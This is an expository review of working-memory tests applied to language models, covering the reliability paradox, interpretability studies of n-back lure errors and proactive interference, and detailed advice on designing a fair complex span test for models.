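One reason may be a problem that Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) describe in *The reliability paradox*. They gave students common laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. Nearly everyone is slower on conflicting flanker rows, so the effect appears in study after study. But people differ little in how much they slow down, so measurement error easily changes how they rank. The retest reliability of the slowing was 0.40 in one group and 0.57 in another. For the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour,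 it was 0.60 and 0.66.

Noise of this size can hide a real link between two tests. If the true correlation between operation span and flanker slowing were 0.50, and their reliabilities were 0.78 and 0.40, the observed correlation would average 0.28. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* later reported improved versions of conflict tasks that measure individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials.

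Noisy human scores can also make models look closer to people than they are. Hou and colleagues express each model's distance from people in human standard deviations, and random error increases that standard deviation. With a reliability of 0.40, a true gap of one standard deviation would appear as 0.63. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains that poor reliability shrinks standardized differences between groups as well as correlations across people.

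Low reliability does not explain weak correlations between tests in models. In CogBattery, the reliability of the models' scores was between 0.87 and 1.00 for every test except the betting one. Yet digit span and n-back correlated at only 0.076 in models, compared with 0.317 in a sample of 345 people.

### Cognitive groupings and random ones

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the psychological labels on their 13 tests were useful for models. They sorted the tests by origin into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own answers). The working-memory group contained digit span, n-back and operation span. If the working-memory label describes a real ability in models, a model's digit span and n-back scores should help predict its operation span score.

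Hou and colleagues left out one family of models at a time, such as Llama, and used the other families to learn how to predict its scores. The baseline prediction for each test used only the main dimension that the other 12 tests share. Adding the scores from other tests in the same psychological group reduced the error by 3 percent, with an interval from −5.9 to 6.0 percent. They repeated the calculation for all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tests into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6 percent of these groupings did at least as well as the psychological one.

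Hou and colleagues checked whether their method could have missed a real grouping by trying it on simulated scores in which the groups were about as distinct as in the human sample. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5 percent of random groupings matched the true one. The result is therefore fairly convincing for these tests, but the predictions were poor with or without the groups, and the text versions of the tests may hide an ability that the models have. Hou and colleagues say that the result does not show that models lack such abilities.

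Human results are also hard to interpret. Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014), in *A task is a task is a task*, argue that the low correlation between complex span and n-back in people is weak evidence about whether the two share an ability, and that researchers need several tests of each format to find out. CogBattery has only one of each. *Exploring the n-back task* adds that n-back is not reliable enough to compare individual people, so even in people it would be a poor reference test for a working-memory group.

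The variation that the models' scores shared was mostly related to model size. The main dimension accounted for 39 percent of the variance in the 13 tests and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's number of weights. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every test, the main dimension still accounted for 27 percent, so size does not fully explain what the scores share.

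### Backward digit span and model size

*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* tested 15 frontier models, which repeated digits in order almost perfectly but did very badly at repeating them in reverse. Their backward scores correlated significantly with scores on two tests of fluid intelligence, Raven's matrices and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids). Similar correlations make span tests interesting in people. The paper argues that a model can hold a list perfectly in its context window and still be limited in working with it, because items interfere with one another while the model rearranges them. If so, backward digit span would measure the "working" part of working memory.

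Two tests can also correlate across models just because bigger models tend to do better on most tests. Similarly, among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both foot size and vocabulary increase with age. Backward digit span seems sensitive to model size. In all three families that de Langis and colleagues tested, the larger model reversed 15 digits far more often than the smaller one, but did no better on operation span.

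If model size were the only link between two tests, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with size. With 15 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to count as significant. Two tests that each correlated with size at 0.72 would reach that threshold without sharing anything else. If each correlated with size at 0.80, as CogBattery found for its main dimension, they would correlate with each other at 0.64.

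Frontier models probably differ less in size than the models in CogBattery, so size alone may explain less among them. General capability, which also depends on training data and methods, is a stronger candidate. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten well-known benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark correlated with this factor at more than 0.76, so general capability alone would make any two of them correlate at about 0.58 or more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the main dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models.

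Some reasoning scores are only weakly related to general capability. In Haznitrama and colleagues' data, scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with the average of 11 general benchmarks (0.09), but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1. The 0.87 correlation comes from only six models, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.20 to 0.99. Finding that backward digit span predicts this separate part of reasoning would be much more interesting than finding a link that general capability explains.

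A researcher can test this by removing what both scores share with general capability, or with size where developers publish it. The remaining correlation between tests x and y, with g held constant, is

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose backward digit span and Raven's matrices each correlate with general capability at 0.80. If they correlate with each other at 0.64, their partial correlation after controlling for general capability is zero. If they correlate at 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.44, which would suggest a link that general capability doesn't explain. With 15 models, even that estimate would be uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.12 to 0.79. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes size in the analysis from the start by treating each capability as a multiple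 of the logarithm of a model's size plus a remainder. For a span test, that remainder could show whether the test measures anything besides model size.

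## Where language models' errors come from

In n-back, a language model can reread every earlier letter before it answers, yet its accuracy still falls as n grows. Many of the mistakes involve lures. Suppose the test is 2-back and the letters are R, T, M, R. The letter two steps before the last R is T, so the correct answer is "no match", but a model may answer "match" because of the R three steps back.

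There are two competing explanations for these errors. In the precision account, the model cannot focus its attention weights sharply enough on the T, so some of the weight falls on the R beside it. In the interference account, the model attends to the T, but the other letters it has read corrupt its decision. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested the two accounts against each other. Gong had also led the 2024 study of ChatGPT's n-back limit and helped make the first case for the precision account.

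### Blurred weights in a one-layer network

At each step, a transformer gives every position $j$ it can see a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. If the right letter has a score of 2, its neighbour has a score of 1, and all other letters have negligible weight, the two weights are 73 and 27 percent, so the model reads a blend of the two letters.

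In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Hantao Zhang argued that this blurring limits performance on n-back. They trained very small transformers, with one layer and one set of attention weights, on sequences of 24 letters. During training, the weights became concentrated on the letter n steps back, and the networks answered more accurately where more weight fell on that letter. Gong and Zhang measured the spread of the weights with entropy, which is 0 when all the weight is on one letter and 0.69 when two letters share it equally. As n increased, entropy rose and accuracy fell. But most of their networks with two layers or several sets of weights were more than 95 percent accurate at every n.

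The spread and the errors went together, but that does not show that one caused the other. Gong later trained 300 one-layer networks, 50 for each n from 1 to 6, and found a more basic problem. A network with one layer and fixed weights can only add up a contribution from each letter, say $f(x)$ for the current letter and $g(y)$ for the earlier one. With the letters R and M, the two matches and the two non-matches have the same total:

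$$[f(R)+g(R)] + [f(M)+g(M)] = [f(R)+g(M)] + [f(M)+g(R)]$$

No threshold can therefore put both matches above both non-matches, so the network has to detect a match through changes in the weights. When Gong fixed the weights on exactly the two letters that needed comparing, performance dropped to chance.

Even in these networks, blurring does not explain why performance declines as n grows. If neighbouring positions became harder to tell apart, the gap between their scores should shrink with n. Instead, the gap rose from 4.5 at 1-back to 6.7 at 5-back before falling to 3.6 at 6-back, and its size did not predict which networks did well. Sharpening the weights made the trained networks worse at every n up to 5.

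A second layer removes the limit. The first layer can copy the letter from n steps back into the current position, and the second can compare the two letters directly. Gong's two-layer networks did equally well at every n, given a suitable position encoding. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, 2026) also found that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly, while various pretrained models still made errors. The precision account therefore holds, at best, for single-layer networks, and the pretrained models that Gong tested have between 6 and 48 layers.

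### Lures in 15 pretrained models

Gong tested 15 models from three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5), with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and then a test sequence with four lures. The earlier answers in the test sequence were always correct, so a model could not build on its own mistakes as Gemma did in Hu and Lewis's experiments. Gong also checked whether models were doing an easier task instead. In 76 of 90 cases, the n-back rule in the instructions fitted the model's answers best.

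Performance was measured with d′, the sensitivity measure from the ChatGPT study, on which guessing scores 0. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. In 2-back, models answered "match" to 79 percent of lures that repeated an item one step from the right distance, but to only 4 percent of other non-matches.

To see where the models attended, Gong picked out the attention heads that mattered most for the task. A head is a part of a layer that computes its own attention weights, and a few heads often account for most of a model's performance. When a model missed a true match, its top five heads usually attended to the right place. In the median model, they attended elsewhere in only 16 percent of misses at 2-back and 7 percent at 3-back.

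The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, differs from the median. Its heads attended elsewhere in 68 percent of misses at 2-back and 51 percent at 3-back. Switching off its ten most important heads also hurt its performance much less than it hurt the small models', so it probably spreads the work over many heads. Nobody knows where the other heads were attending. Gong acknowledges that the findings about individual heads may not apply to models with more than 14 billion weights.

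The pattern reverses for lures. In 91 to 96 percent of cases where a model mistook a lure for a match, the heads gave more weight to a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, than to the correct one. Gong explains that these heads select lines by whether they contain the current letter, and on a lure trial that letter is at the wrong distance. To answer correctly, the model also has to use the distance.

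Gong therefore checked whether the models had computed the distance. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test what information they contain. Gong used one to tell matches from lures and scored it by how often it ranked a random match above a random lure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median score was 1.00 at 2-back and 0.98 at 3-back. Scored the same way, the models' preference for "match" over "no match" reached only 0.63 and 0.58. Even when a model mistook a lure for a match at 2-back, the probe identified it as a lure 95 percent of the time.

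The distance was therefore available inside the model, but the answer hardly reflected it. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so this result alone does not show where the decision went wrong.

### Sharpening the weights or removing the letters

Gong then changed the models while they did the task. One main change was sharpening, which means lowering $\tau$. Setting $\tau$ to 0.67 raises the weight on the right letter in the two-letter example from 73 to 82 percent. For the other main change, Gong found the directions in the model's activations that encode which letter is present, and halved the activations' component along those directions in every earlier line except the one with the right letter. The other lines stayed in place, but their letters became harder to identify.

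| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove a random component of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the right letter's identity (2-back and 3-back only) | −1.54 |
| Switch off the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Switch off ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

The typical false-alarm rate before any change was 23 percent. With the same hit rate, a gain of 0.05 would lower it to about 21.5 percent, and a gain of 0.60 would lower it to 9 percent, which matches the measured median after removing the other letters. Removing them helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's score at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above its unaided score of 2.42 at 2-back.

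Xiong and colleagues had already reported that suppressing letter content improves performance. Gong replicated their method, which removes a single direction, and got a median gain of 0.11, about a fifth as much.

These experiments are good evidence against one version of the precision account, in which most of the weight is on the right letter and a little too much spills onto its neighbours. They are weaker evidence against the general idea that the model attends to the wrong item. Only its letter makes an item a lure, so blurring that letter would prevent the error under either account. Sharpening could not help much on lure trials, because the heads already give the lure more weight than the right item, and sharpening increases that weight. The removal also requires the experimenter to know which line is right, so it can't be used to improve a model in practice.

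Both accounts seem to apply to lure errors. The heads attend to the wrong position because the letter there matches, and the model then answers without using what it has computed about distance.

Not all n-back errors are of this kind. In the 2-back test of *CogBattery*, models answered "match" to 33 percent of ordinary non-matches, compared with 7 percent for people. The models accepted true matches only 5 percentage points more often than lures, while the gap for people was 37 points. These models had to continue from their own earlier answers, whereas Gong's models saw solved examples and correct earlier answers. Many of the extra false alarms in *CogBattery* may therefore come from the format or from a tendency to answer "match".

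### Old values against new ones

In n-back, the right letter changes at every step. Other tests change the facts instead, so that an old answer competes with a new one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock", with 46 categories in random order. Each category had between 3 and 400 values, and at the end the model had to give the latest value in every category.

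Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of values doubled. Medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy, and all but one were close to zero at 400 values, while the largest declined more slowly. When there were few old values, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. When there were more old values, wrong answers came from further back, and at the highest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

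Adding values also lengthens the text, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the text length fixed and changed only the number of categories to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5 percent with 46. The text length and the number of old values per category were the same in both cases, so the drop came from having to report more answers.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts of equal length with and without repeated changes to the same variable. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without the changes and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

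Telling a model to ignore the old values helped little. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category, accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than 10 percentage points, and the remaining errors clustered around the instruction's position. They got better results from a fake exchange in which a user asked for all the current values, an assistant answered, and the user started a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values as it had at 30 to 45 without it.

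Wang and Sun contrast this with memory experiments in which people's recall levels off as old values pile up. Wang's project page gives human accuracy as about 100 percent, but that figure is for a demonstration that invites visitors to read the latest value off the list. Nobody seems to have tested people's memory for the full stream of 46 categories.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on similar streams, asking for either the first or the latest value in a category. With three values per category, average accuracy was 94 percent on both questions. With 300, it was 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. All 39 models were better overall at recalling the first value. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, because new associations disrupt old ones more than old ones disrupt new ones.

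Some of the most extreme results look like technical failures. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest values, and o4-mini also scored 22.0 for latest values. A model gets exactly 22.0 if it gets everything right with three values per category and nothing right with ten or more. Interference should build up more gradually than that. Reasoning models may have reached their output limit before answering, as some did in Wang and Sun's tests. Across all models, 42.5 percent of the errors on the latest value were missing answers, and 56.1 percent were older values from the right category.

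Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the design of transformers makes them favour early text, but say they have not tested this by examining attention weights. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest ones, so a model can have almost no such bias.

Guo and colleagues did look inside. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, a probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85 percent, much as in Gong's study. But the attention weights were also in the wrong place. Guo and colleagues measured the share of weight that went to old values,

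$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

and found it 19.4 percentage points higher when the model was wrong than when it was right, after adjusting for length. They explain this partly by numbers. If the current value's score is 1 higher than that of each old value, it gets 58 percent of the weight against two old values, but only 25 percent against eight. Together, the old values can win even though each one alone would lose.

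Guo and colleagues corrected most of these errors in several families of models by moving the weight towards the current value, without retraining. This is compatible with Gong's finding that sharper weights barely help, because sharpening strengthens whatever the heads already favour, even when that is the wrong item.

A small model can also lose track of a value that nothing has replaced. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) assigned one word to one name and another word to a second name, with filler text after each, and asked for the first word. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a probe could still recover the right one 74 percent of the time, against 2 percent by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got 0 of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the prompt repeated the correct assignment along the way.

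Newer models handle the simple versions much better. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues also tested logs of 2,048 linked operations, such as parcels moving between slots in a warehouse. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, though the output limit cut off nine of Claude's other replies. Both models were right every time when the prompt stated the final position directly. The failures on the long logs involve working out a long chain of changes as well as choosing between old and new values.

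### How far this applies to operation span

No published study appears to have looked inside a language model while it did operation span. The two studies that gave models the test analysed only the models' answers, as did Emura and Sugawara with their mixture of sums and sentences. Any explanation of the errors therefore has to draw on studies of other tasks, and applying those findings to operation span is not straightforward.

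Every letter in an operation span set remains correct until recall, so a model has no old values to reject unless the software runs several sets in one conversation and leaves the earlier letters in view. A set also has at most seven letters, while the larger models in *Unable to Forget* made no errors with 138 entries (three values in each of 46 categories). Interference from old values is therefore unlikely to explain why a third of the models in *CogBattery* failed with three letters, though it may begin to matter with much longer sets.

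Retrieving items by position seems more relevant, because people and models have to recall the letters in order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how language models retrieve a word from a group of linked words, with up to 20 groups in the text. One mechanism uses the group's position. It works well for the first and last groups but is imprecise in the middle, where it often points to a nearby group. Two other mechanisms, which rely on the words themselves, then help the model find the right one. The letters in operation span are random and have no linked words to identify them, so these two mechanisms may help less. If so, a model should swap neighbouring letters in the middle of long sets, which would suggest that it had retrieved the wrong item.

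The sums could also interfere with recall by supplying wrong answers. With the digit lists of de Langis and colleagues, for example, a model might recall digits from the sums instead of the list. Comparing recall of digits and letters with the same sums would show whether this kind of competition lowers recall, without requiring access to the model's activations.

Gong and Xiong and colleagues both see a resemblance to interference theories of human memory, in which the right item is available but others compete with it. The resemblance holds at that level, but *CogBattery* cautions that a lure effect in both people and models does not establish a shared mechanism. The best-developed interference model of complex span, SOB-CS, works quite differently from a transformer. In SOB-CS, a sum distorts the stored letter before it. A language model that reads from left to right computes its representation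 of a letter only from the text up to that letter. Later sums can't change that representation, so they can cause errors only when the model retrieves information from the earlier text and uses it.

Gong's experiments also contain nothing like the removal step in SOB-CS, in which people use free time to clear a sum from memory. Gong removed the competing letters by editing the model's activations from outside.

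## Building a complex span test for a machine

Before giving a language model a complex span test, a researcher should decide what the score will be evidence of, because that settles most of the later choices. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78 percent defined the ability they tested, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested. A definition of "working memory" in a model would be contested too, so it is safer to write down a claim specific enough that the results could show it to be false.

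| Claim | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| Solving sums lowers recall of a list that the model can still read | A visible list and the four conditions described below |
| The model keeps the right items when it has room for only a few | A limited store, enforced by software |
| The model recalls more than people do | People who take the same version |
| Models that do well on this test also reason better | Many models, other tests and an allowance for general capability |

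None of these designs can show whether a missing letter was lost or merely not found. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, make this point with a simple model. They gave language models lists of names, each paired with a task, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. If $s$ is the probability that a model retains a pair, $a$ the probability that it finds a pair it has retained, and $b$ the probability of a lucky guess, then

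$$\text{recall} = b + (1-b)\,s\,a$$

If neither model guesses, one that retains 80 percent of the pairs and retrieves all of those scores 0.80, and so does one that retains every pair but retrieves only 80 percent. To claim that a model "forgot", a researcher therefore needs evidence from inside it, such as the probes and edits that Gong used on n-back.

### A visible list or a limited store

Leaving the list in the context window takes no extra programming and matches how people normally use these models. The score then measures how well the model picks the right items out of a text. A limited store is closer to the human test but harder to build than it looks.

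Wang and colleagues tried both, using their four-entry store of notes for the second. The table shows the longest list of digits that some of their models could recall, up to the test's maximum of 20.

| | Digits in view | Notes only | Notes only, in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 0 | 0 |

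People averaged 6.9 digits forward and 5.9 in reverse from memory. The Qwen and Llama 70B scores look human on forward recall, but much of the limit came from the instructions. The prompt told each model to behave like a person, to put one to three items in an entry and never to pack a long run into one. A model that followed these instructions could store at most 12 digits. Claude and GPT-5.4 must have put five or more digits in some entries, unless they stored a few in the entries' labels, which the model also writes. Their scores partly measure how closely they followed the instructions. Llama 3 8B probably scored 0 because it had trouble using the store, since it is hard to believe that it could remember no digits.

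In a stricter version, the software would enforce the limit. After each step it would delete everything except the instructions and a note of, say, four letters at most, and reject any longer note. This test can show how well the model uses the space, but it can't measure capacity, which the researcher has set. With seven different letters from a pool of 12, a model that keeps four and guesses the rest can expect to get about 62 percent right. If the model reaches that level on a plain list but falls well below it when sums come between the letters, the sums have probably displaced letters from the note or disrupted how the model uses it.

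### Fresh items and sets long enough to fail

The software should generate a new random list and new equations for every set. Bean and colleagues found that 38 percent of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which raises the risk that models saw it in training. They recommend generating test items by program and keeping some back for later tests. Half of the equations should be false, with wrong answers close enough to the right ones that a model has to do the arithmetic to reject them. The items to remember should be letters, since digits also appear in the equations.

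The human test uses 12 letters, so a set without repeats can't be longer than 12 items, which is too short for a strong model. Longer sets need words from a large pool. Set sizes should start at one item and grow until recall clearly drops in the hardest condition.

If a model is still perfect at the longest set, the test has not measured its limit. Ravulapalli and Chadha first tested lists of up to 24 pairs, and some models had not yet fallen to half of their single-pair performance (allowing for guessing). When they extended the lists to 64 pairs, one of these models, OPT-1.3B, reached its halfway point at about 38. Another had not reached its halfway point even at 64, so they reported it as beyond the range and left it out of the fit. The 20 digits in Wang and colleagues' table should likewise be read as "at least 20".

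### Notes and reasoning before the answer

A model that may write before it answers can rehearse the list. Forbidding this brings the test closer to the human one, but it handicaps models trained to reason in writing, some of which can't turn the reasoning off. Unless the researcher's claim requires one version, it is best to run both and report them separately. The researcher should save the reasoning where the developer makes it available, since it shows whether the model did the sums and how often it repeated the letters. If the test uses a limited store, the software also has to delete the reasoning after each step, or the list will remain in it.

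Banning written reasoning doesn't stop a model from doing extra computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that meaningless filler between a question and its answer made several open models more accurate. When researchers told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words, it often produced the filler itself. In those attempts its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7 to 39.2 percent with 25 dots, and to 45.8 percent with 25 counting tokens.

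The limit on reply length should be generous. Replies that are cut off should be recorded in a separate column, because the model may have answered correctly with more room.

### Gates, wording and scoring

A minimal-performance gate should test separately whether the model can recall a single item with no intervening task, judge the equations without a list to remember, and answer in a format that the scoring program can read. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded Pythia-70M because it failed the recall test, getting a single pair right only 7 percent of the time when guessing would give 4 percent. Bean and colleagues suggest testing strict answer formats on their own and allowing retries, which distinguishes a model that can't format its answer from one that can't do the task.

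The gate in *CogBattery* used operation span with sets of three letters. This is a reasonable way to remove models that can't do the task, but it may also remove the models that the sums disrupt most, which a study of interruption needs. A gate that tested letter recall and sums separately would keep them. Whichever gate the researcher uses, its trials should not count toward the score, and the report should give results with and without the models that failed. Passing a gate is weak evidence that a model understands the task. *CogBattery* points out that a model can pass the gate for the flanker task by reading the neighbouring symbols, because the gate uses only rows where they match the middle one.

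Small changes in wording can reverse a ranking, so the researcher should write several versions of the instructions before seeing any results and use all of them in every condition. The spread between versions is then part of the uncertainty in the score. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The researcher should give partial credit for recall and provide the model with an equivalent of the "blank" button in the human test. Equation accuracy should be reported alongside the recall score. The researcher should also keep the raw answers, since two groups with similar scores can make quite different errors. When Wang and colleagues told models to imitate a person with limited memory, 87 percent of the models' wrong digit lists had the right length, compared with 55 percent of people's. Models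 that answered from notes often cut the list short, which people rarely did.

### People on the same version

About a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a human comparison. An old average from a mouse-driven laboratory test is a poor substitute for testing people on the new version, with the same items, instructions, gates and scoring. Wang and colleagues tested people on their own tasks, replacing the spoken digits of the usual digit span test with digits shown one at a time on a screen, to match what the models received. They paid each participant 20 dollars for a session of up to an hour.

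A text version with equations will probably lose many participants. When Emura and Sugawara held people to the same accuracy rules as their models, only 42 percent passed, even though people got only the easiest sums. At that rate, a researcher who wants 50 usable participants would need to recruit about 118.

When people take the test, each line has to disappear before the next one appears, or they will copy the list. A model that can still access the list is doing a different task, even if the text is identical. Testing a second group of people who may look back would show how much of the gap between human and model scores comes from that difference. Most people in this group will probably have near-perfect scores.

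### Four conditions

A single operation span score can be low because the text was long, because the equations were distracting, or because the model had to solve them. Four versions of the test can separate these causes. Each uses the same lists in a fresh conversation and differs only in what comes between the letters.

| Condition | Between the letters | What the model has to do with it |
|---|---|---|
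| List alone | Nothing | |
| Neutral filler | Meaningless text as long as the equations | Ignore it |
| Equations to ignore | Equations | Ignore them |
| Equations to judge | The same equations | Say whether each is true |

For a person, the third condition would be a distraction and the fourth an interruption. Emura and Sugawara used a sentence instead of a list and had versions of the first, third and fourth conditions, but none with neutral filler. So when a model did worse with equations in the text, they can't tell whether the equations or the extra length caused it.

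Prompt length alone can lower a model's accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. It got 97 percent right. They then put filler between the values and the question, and masked it so that the model could not attend to it. Accuracy fell to about 86 percent with 3,750 tokens of filler and to just under half with 30,000. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the same task with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space. A set of seven letters and sums is a few hundred tokens long at most, so its length should have very little effect on accuracy. Length may matter when a small model is given sets long enough to test a strong one.

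The filler must have as many tokens as the equations, counted with the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because texts with the same number of characters can have very different token counts. It should contain no letters or numbers that could be mistaken for list items. Dots can raise accuracy, so a pilot is needed to check whether the filler is neutral. If two kinds of filler give clearly different recall, neither is a safe baseline.

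The conditions should also have the same number of turns. One way is to have the model reply "OK" after each line in the first three conditions and "true" or "false" in the fourth. Otherwise the fourth differs from the third in two ways, because the model solves the equations and also adds its own replies to the conversation. The instructions should be the same except for the sentence about what to do with the equations. An instruction to put the equations first, for example, shouldn't appear only in the fourth condition.

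### An invented example

Suppose a model recalls these shares of the letters:

| Condition | Recall | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 0.98 | |
| Neutral filler | 0.97 | 0.01 (length cost) |
| Equations to ignore | 0.94 | 0.03 (distraction cost) |
| Equations to judge | 0.80 | 0.14 (interruption cost) |

The total loss is 0.18, and more than three quarters of it appears only when the model has to judge the equations. A researcher who ran only the first and last conditions would see the same loss but couldn't tell how much of it came from longer text or from the mere presence of equations.

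Detecting smaller drops in performance requires more sets. If the difference between two conditions varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 0.20, then 100 sets give a 95 percent interval of about 0.04 either side of each estimated drop. The drop from interruption is clearly above zero, at 0.10 to 0.18, but the drop from distraction could be zero. With 400 sets the interval shrinks to 0.02 either side, which is enough to establish the drop from distraction but not the drop from length.

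All of this assumes that the model solved the equations. If it judged 97 percent of them correctly, the 0.14 drop in recall can be attributed to solving them. If it judged 52 percent correctly, it did little better than guessing, so solving equations can't explain the drop. The drop may instead come from having to choose an answer after every line, or from confusion about the instructions.

Poor accuracy on the sums can also hide the effect of interruption. Suppose recall in the fourth condition were 0.93, so that interruption lowered it by only 0.01. If the sums were accurate, the model would seem almost unaffected by interruption. With accuracy at 52 percent, it probably ignored the equations, which would make the fourth condition in effect a repeat of the third.

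A baseline for the equations alone helps with the cases in between. A model that judges 97 percent of equations correctly without a list to remember and 75 percent with one has lost accuracy on both tasks, so the recall score understates how much combining them lowers performance.

Dropping every set with a wrong sum, as Emura and Sugawara did with their trials, may understate the effect of interruption, because those sets may be the ones where the two tasks interfered most. Suppose the model got all the sums right in 60 percent of the sets, and recalled 0.92 of the letters in those sets and 0.62 in the others. Its average recall is still 0.80, but in the sets with no wrong sums, interruption lowers recall by only 0.02. A report should give the drop in recall both for all sets and for the sets with no wrong sums.

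### Why every condition needs a set of one

Filler can make a model worse at recalling even a single item, which is different from making it worse at long lists. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, 256 tokens of unrelated filler lowered recall of a single pair by a median of 0.137 across 12 models. The drop was 0.016 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but 0.538 for Pythia-410M.

They also measured how many pairs a model could handle before its recall fell halfway to chance. The filler roughly halved that number when they measured the fall from the model's single-pair score without filler, but hardly changed it in the typical model when they measured from the single-pair score with filler. Both calculations are correct, but publishing only one would misrepresent the filler's effect.

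Their formula predicts how a model would do if filler only lowered its starting point:

$$p_{\text{filler}}(K) = b + (C_{\text{filler}} - b)\,\frac{p_{\text{alone}}(K) - b}{C_{\text{alone}} - b}$$

Here $p(K)$ is recall with $K$ items, $C$ is recall with one item and $b$ is chance. In a letter test with 12 possible letters, $b$ is about 0.08. If a model without filler recalls a single letter every time and 0.70 of a seven-letter list, and with filler recalls a single letter 0.80 of the time, the formula predicts a recall of 0.57 for seven letters with filler. A score close to that would mean that the filler makes each letter harder to report, but no more so in a long list than in a short one. A score of 0.40 would mean that the filler also makes long lists harder. The same calculation works for the two equation conditions.

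### Changing one thing at a time

The four conditions hold the difficulty of the material fixed. To find out which kind of difficulty hurts a model's performance, a researcher has to vary several kinds independently. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) does this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some people, such as Brent, who wears green socks, and then lists statements that change their clothes or habits one after another. At the end the model has to say, for instance, what colour Brent's socks are.

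A program generates the puzzles and can vary the number of statements (20 to 250), the number of people and attributes, and the share of statements that affect the person in the question. The irrelevant statements look just like the relevant ones. Kaiser and colleagues tested 140 combinations on 22 reasoning models, with 100 puzzles per combination for most of the open models.

Accuracy fell most as the number of statements grew. With 250 statements, only GPT-5 (0.76) and o3 (0.68) solved more than half the puzzles. Adding people and attributes also lowered accuracy in all the models. Most models did worst when roughly a quarter to a half of the statements were relevant, and better when the share was very low or very high.

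The settings affect each other. In a puzzle of 100 statements, a relevant share of 5 percent means 5 changes to follow among 95 distractions. Raising the share removes distractions but adds changes to follow, which may be why accuracy is lowest in the middle. The "difficulty" setting also changes the length in tokens, because adding attributes makes each statement longer. In a complex span test, the number of letters and the total length should likewise stay fixed while the difficulty of the sums changes.

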